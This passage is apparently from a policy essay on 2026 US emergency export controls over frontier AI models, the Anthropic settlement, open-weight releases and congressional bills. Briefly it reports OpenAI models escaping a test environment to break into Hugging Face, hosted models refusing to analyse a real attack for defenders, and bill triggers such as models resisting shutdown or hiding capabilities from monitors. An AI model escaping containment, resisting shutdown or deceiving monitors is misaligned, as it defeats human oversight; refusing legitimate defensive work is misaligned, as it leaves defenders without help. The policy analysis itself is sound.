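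Cloud providers and hosting companies can act within hours, which makes them more useful in an emergency. A provider that learns a customer is using a model for attacks can close the account and may be able to keep the evidence. But providers don't normally look at what their customers run, and most customers would object if they did. The law is also uncertain. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank in Washington, says export controls have expanded to remote cloud computing, but the bill that would clearly give the Commerce Department this power has passed only the House.

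The administration has considered stronger measures against Chinese models. Axios reported that officials had weighed an order allowing American companies to host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence before supplying them. They had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou. Lawfare reported that more than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

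An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and argues for banning open-weight models that fail a safety review. The usual objection is that law-abiding companies would obey the ban while criminals downloaded the model anyway. The article compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent. It is right that a law can reduce harm without stopping everyone. A ban would make a model harder to find and would probably reduce casual misuse. But defenders would lose the model completely, and the attackers most able to do serious damage are also the most able to get a copy.

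### The days before publication

The best time to act on an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published their results on K3 four days before the planned release. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching the model.

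Governments outside China couldn't have stopped Moonshot, but they could use such an interval to run the hosted version on important software and warn its makers about what they find. A government with authority over the developer could also ask for a delay or require a licence to export the weights. Requiring a licence is much harder after publication, because published software is exempt.

The US review framework does little about copies that can't be recalled. It covers closed models, and Axios reported that it explicitly excludes open models that developers have already released. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because their developers have no reason to cooperate with it. That explains why the framework can't deal with Kimi, but it doesn't justify ignoring an American model such as Amazon's Ergo. An American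 developer that plans to publish the weights of a very capable model needs a review more than one that can withdraw its model later.

China's government could influence future releases more than any American export control could, since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The government hasn't settled on a policy. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech. Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new models, and Uren expected the period of frequent open releases to end. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro three months later, so that period hadn't ended by November.

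### The case for open release

People who want developers to publish weights can accept that criminals will use them and still argue that relying on hosted models also leaves people exposed. Hugging Face found this in July after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. When its staff asked leading hosted models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. According to Uren, this let the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of its sensitive data left the company.

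Better access programmes could solve part of this problem. A hosted model with fewer refusals for approved defenders might have done the same job, but Hugging Face couldn't wait for approval. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that rarely gets a security review. The people who maintain that software may never qualify for Glasswing or Daybreak, but they can download a model or pay someone to run it.

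Open weights also make independent checks easier. A researcher can test the same copy again a year later, examine what happens inside the model and repeat someone else's experiment exactly. The provider of a hosted model can change it or refuse access, as Anthropic did when it left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. Independent checks can find weaknesses in a published model, but its developer can't make everyone install the corrected version.

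The June shutdown strengthened the argument about dependence on one state. A letter from Lutnick could not have switched off a model running on a French hospital's own server. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Much of that growth probably reflects price, and it began well before the June order. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical of hospitals or banks.

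A downloaded model gives its owner only limited independence. The hospital could keep using its copy if Beijing banned new releases, but it would get no better models from China, while attackers and closed models kept improving. The hospital would also need its own chips and staff to run the model safely. An open-weight model is a useful backup for a hosted one if the hospital can afford this, and staff can test the backup before the next emergency.

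## Lifting emergency controls and reviewing how they were used

The June order had no published end date. It would have stayed in force if Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had done nothing, because an "is informed" letter applies until the department withdraws or changes it. Anthropic could apply for a licence in the meantime.

Whether an order expires by default determines who has to act. If it lapses after 30 days, officials must find the time and evidence to renew it. If it has no end date, the developer and its customers must persuade officials to lift it.

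### The terms of the June settlement

Lutnick lifted the order in two letters, on 26 and 30 June. He published no criteria for either decision, so it's unclear how much the new classifier mattered compared with Anthropic's promises.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) identifies three commitments in the second letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The letter ends with a warning that "Commerce reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter". The department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, which could mean almost anything, including events that Anthropic can't control.

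Anthropic described its side in more detail, as four commitments:

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access | Officials can test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Who decides which models qualify, and how long the tests last |
| Rapid information sharing | Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and lets them test the new safeguards | What counts as significant, and how fast is "quickly" |
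| Joint research | Anthropic provides dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" | How many people and how much computing |
| A common standard | Anthropic works with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing | A date, and whether competitors will agree |

Officials can check the first promise most easily, because they know whether they have received a model. The second is harder to check, because they may never hear of a jailbreak that Anthropic doesn't report. Anthropic could provide almost any amount of computing and claim to have kept the third. Keeping the fourth depends partly on its competitors.

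No contract or court order containing these promises is public. The government's main way to enforce them is to restore the licence requirement, which might take the models away from everyone again. That is far out of proportion to a small breach, such as a report that arrives two days late, so officials will probably overlook small breaches. Anthropic can enforce even less. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing the controls, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

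In practice, the conditions regulate Anthropic, because they specify how it should prepare future products and ignoring them could cost it a large part of its income. But they bind only one company, their exact terms are secret, and nobody else could comment on them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gets companies to accept conditions under threat of legal action, but it publishes the proposed terms, takes comments for 30 days and usually sets an end date, often 20 years ahead.

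Anthropic might have accepted some of the terms without pressure. It had already worked with officials for nearly two years on testing before release, and it says the law should impose such rules on every developer. But outsiders can't tell which terms it would have accepted freely, because it negotiated them while its best models were offline.

Anthropic's customers had no part in the settlement. Spencer Fane advises them to protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring a supplier to tell them about any threatened export control and help them move to another model. A large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but a small software company would have to accept whatever the developer offered.

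### What Congress asked

The four Members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked 12 questions and requested a reply by 26 June. Their questions included what criteria the department would use to withdraw the requirement, restore public access or grant a licence, how long each decision would take, and who in the administration would make it. They also asked whether officials had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and whether any other developer had received a similar letter.

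They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to leave the questions unanswered. Lutnick partly lifted the order on the day of their deadline, but no reply to the letter is publicly known.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, gave Congress some answers when he testified in July. If he is right that the law required no review by other departments, that is a reason to change it. The Defense and Energy departments have specialists who might have asked what a shutdown would do to people using Mythos 5 to repair their systems.

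Kessler also explained how the order fits with the voluntary review of new models. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could require the next developer to submit its model. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the review process in the June executive order. This supports Conner's view that the review is voluntary only in name. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releases, but told a Republican critic that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security.

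Several senators sent the administration a separate letter about the unpublished review framework, according to the Center for American Progress. No answer to that letter is publicly known either.

### Two proposals from outside government

Rasser wants Congress to build an independent AI security agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and to create a narrow emergency power. He thinks Congress has to create both together, because officials with no emergency power would go back to export law whenever the agency found something alarming. They would also restrict models based on claims that nobody had properly tested if there were no agency.

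His procedure would work like this:

1. The agency reviews each important model for 30 days before release, and keeps the results.
2. When someone reports an acute threat, its staff spend up to 72 hours checking that particular claim against those results.
3. If the claim holds up, the government issues a temporary order that fits the danger, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to restricted access or, in the worst cases, a full emergency order.
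4. Independent testers check the finding, and the agency gives a written decision within 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses.

In June, the 72 hours would have started with Amazon's warning on Thursday the 11th and ended on Sunday. That is little time, but checking one claim takes much less work than testing a whole model. The check would be harder with a model the agency had never seen, such as one from a foreign developer that had skipped the review.

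The agency would also need far more staff. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

The Center for American Progress has a less specific proposal. It would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but officials would have to disclose what they had done, and the developer could go to court. Congress might also be able to override them. These safeguards would apply whichever law officials used, so they couldn't avoid a new law by returning to the old one. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* similarly argues that export powers shouldn't be a "black box" operating alongside the rules for AI.

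The override is the weakest of these ideas. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a bill, which the president can veto. Congress would have much more control if an order lapsed after a month or two unless it voted to extend it, though a divided Congress might then let a necessary order lapse.

### The bills in Congress

Two of the four House members who wrote to Lutnick introduced their own bills on 23 July, five weeks after the letter. Both would create an emergency power over AI models, but for different dangers.

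The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill led by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

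An emergency under this bill would begin with a provisional order. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order without limit by making a new written finding each time.

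The bill answers several of the questions in the June letter. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it if those conditions are met or the danger has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days.

Under this bill, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before any judge could review whether the evidence supported it. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the courts might never review it. But the bill stops the secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

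The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason for using export law in June was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason, say it had nothing to do with an imminent catastrophe, and use export law again. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring the procedure for any emergency restriction on a model, whatever reason officials give.

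The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill written by California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

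Lieu's bill probably would not have allowed the June order. Its definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which is how Amazon found the jailbreak. A criminal tricking a model into writing an exploit is also a different problem from a model acting against its developer's wishes. The bill fits the July break-in at Hugging Face better, since OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, but OpenAI could argue that the incident was still part of a test.

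An order under Lieu's bill has no expiry date. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to reply. If the secretary doesn't reply, the request counts as refused and the model stays off. Under Rasser's plan, by contrast, the restriction would end if officials said nothing.

| Proposal | What triggers an order | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
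| Rasser's agency | A credible, acute threat, checked within 72 hours | Lapses without a written decision in 30 days | Courts |
| Center for American Progress | A risk to national security | Temporary, with no length given | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A hearing within the department, then a federal court after a final order |
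| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has already happened | None | A request within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the larger Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years and give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to write risk plans before releasing new models and report serious safety incidents. These duties are permanent, so they lack the trigger, time limit and appeal that an emergency order needs.

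None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The larger plan is only a draft, although in June a House committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

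The Senate has been no quicker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes three AI measures there, none scheduled for a vote. Senator Mark Warner explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If he's right, Congress may write its emergency law during an emergency, when it has little time to think about how the powers should end.

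### The case for speed, secrecy and leverage

Officials have good reasons to resist some of these limits. A hearing takes days, while an attacker may need only hours. If officials warn a developer that a shutdown is coming, the news could leak and people who know the jailbreak might rush to use it. Others could also learn the technique from a detailed public explanation.

The FRONTIER Act meets most of the need for speed and secrecy by letting the secretary act without notice, remove sensitive details from published orders and give Congress a classified annex. So that need can justify explaining an order later, or explaining it fully only to people with security clearances, but it doesn't justify never explaining it.

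Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a different argument in an October interview. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with AI companies that don't cooperate (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under controls within two hours. He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

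A credible threat can be useful because a developer that knows officials can act within hours has a strong reason to respond and fix a problem quickly, which might make a shutdown unnecessary. But failing to cooperate with the government is a much broader offence than selling a dangerous model, and officials could use the same threat to win a contract dispute. Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex", according to Rasser. Written reasons and court review would protect the public from decisions made out of spite, and officials from being falsely accused of making them.

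Michael also cited past limits on exporting encryption. Those limits are a poor precedent for his case, because the government lifted most of them in 2000 after they had weakened ordinary people's security.

Other critics worry that AI companies would end up controlling a new agency, which political scientists call capture. Rasser replies that the June order already looked like capture, because a competitor reported privately to a cabinet secretary and officials decided the matter behind closed doors. To protect the agency he proposes from capture, he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, limit moves between the agency and industry, and use several competing testers. Congress would fund the agency from taxes, and it would close unless Congress periodically renewed it.

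Rasser goes too far in saying that the agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. A captured agency can favour the same companies for years, which is worse than the influence a private phone call can have on one decision today. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. US aviation officials relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the safety approval work on the 737 MAX. Fixed terms may not protect the agency's leaders from dismissal, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The best safeguard is probably Rasser's requirement for unclassified written findings, which outsiders could check no matter who ran the agency.

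### How declared emergencies persist

A time limit does little good if officials can easily renew an order. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency continuously since 1933, and that about 470 laws gave the government special powers because of it. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

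To renew an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the president only has to publish a short notice and tell Congress. By 2025 presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the act, and more than 40 were still in force. They had renewed the one over Iran more than 40 times.

Congress has mostly ignored the six-month reviews. It originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the 1983 Supreme Court decision removed that power. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. By 2025 Congress had ended only one emergency by resolution, the one over Covid-19. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

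The FRONTIER Act is stricter because the secretary would need a new finding, based on current facts, every 90 days. How much this helps depends on how seriously officials take the requirement. A final order would need four renewals to last more than a year. If each renewal had an independent 90% chance of approval, about 66% of orders would last that long, compared with about 6% if the chance were 50%.

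The comparison with national emergencies is limited because many of the old ones support sanctions that few Americans notice, whereas the June order angered a rich company and its customers and ended in 18 days. A future order that cut off only foreigners might last much longer. Although the controls have been lifted, the department's claim that it can reimpose them has no end date.

### A checklist for judging an emergency order

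Outsiders usually can't see the secret evidence behind an emergency order, but they can still ask how officials decided to issue it and how it will end. On the first day, officials may be able to answer only some of these questions. After a month, they should be able to answer all of them, in private to a congressional committee if necessary.

| Question | The June order |
|---|---|
| What harm do officials fear, and has anyone tested the claim? | Officials feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but published no technical evidence |
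| Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere? | Anthropic says yes for Amazon's finding; officials have published no comparison |
| Does the law clearly allow the order? | Lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled |
| Would a milder measure have worked? | A new filter was enough by 30 June; nobody has said publicly whether the two sides considered a temporary one on 12 June |
| Did the developer see the evidence and get a chance to fix the problem? | The two sides disagree |
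| Did anyone outside the department check the decision? | Other departments did not review it |
| When does the order end if nobody acts? | No end date was public |
| What would make officials lift it, or bring it back? | They published no criteria for either |
| Who can appeal, and how soon? | Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the law leaves little room for a court challenge |
| Have officials explained themselves since? | Kessler answered some questions at a hearing; no reply to the House members' letter is public |
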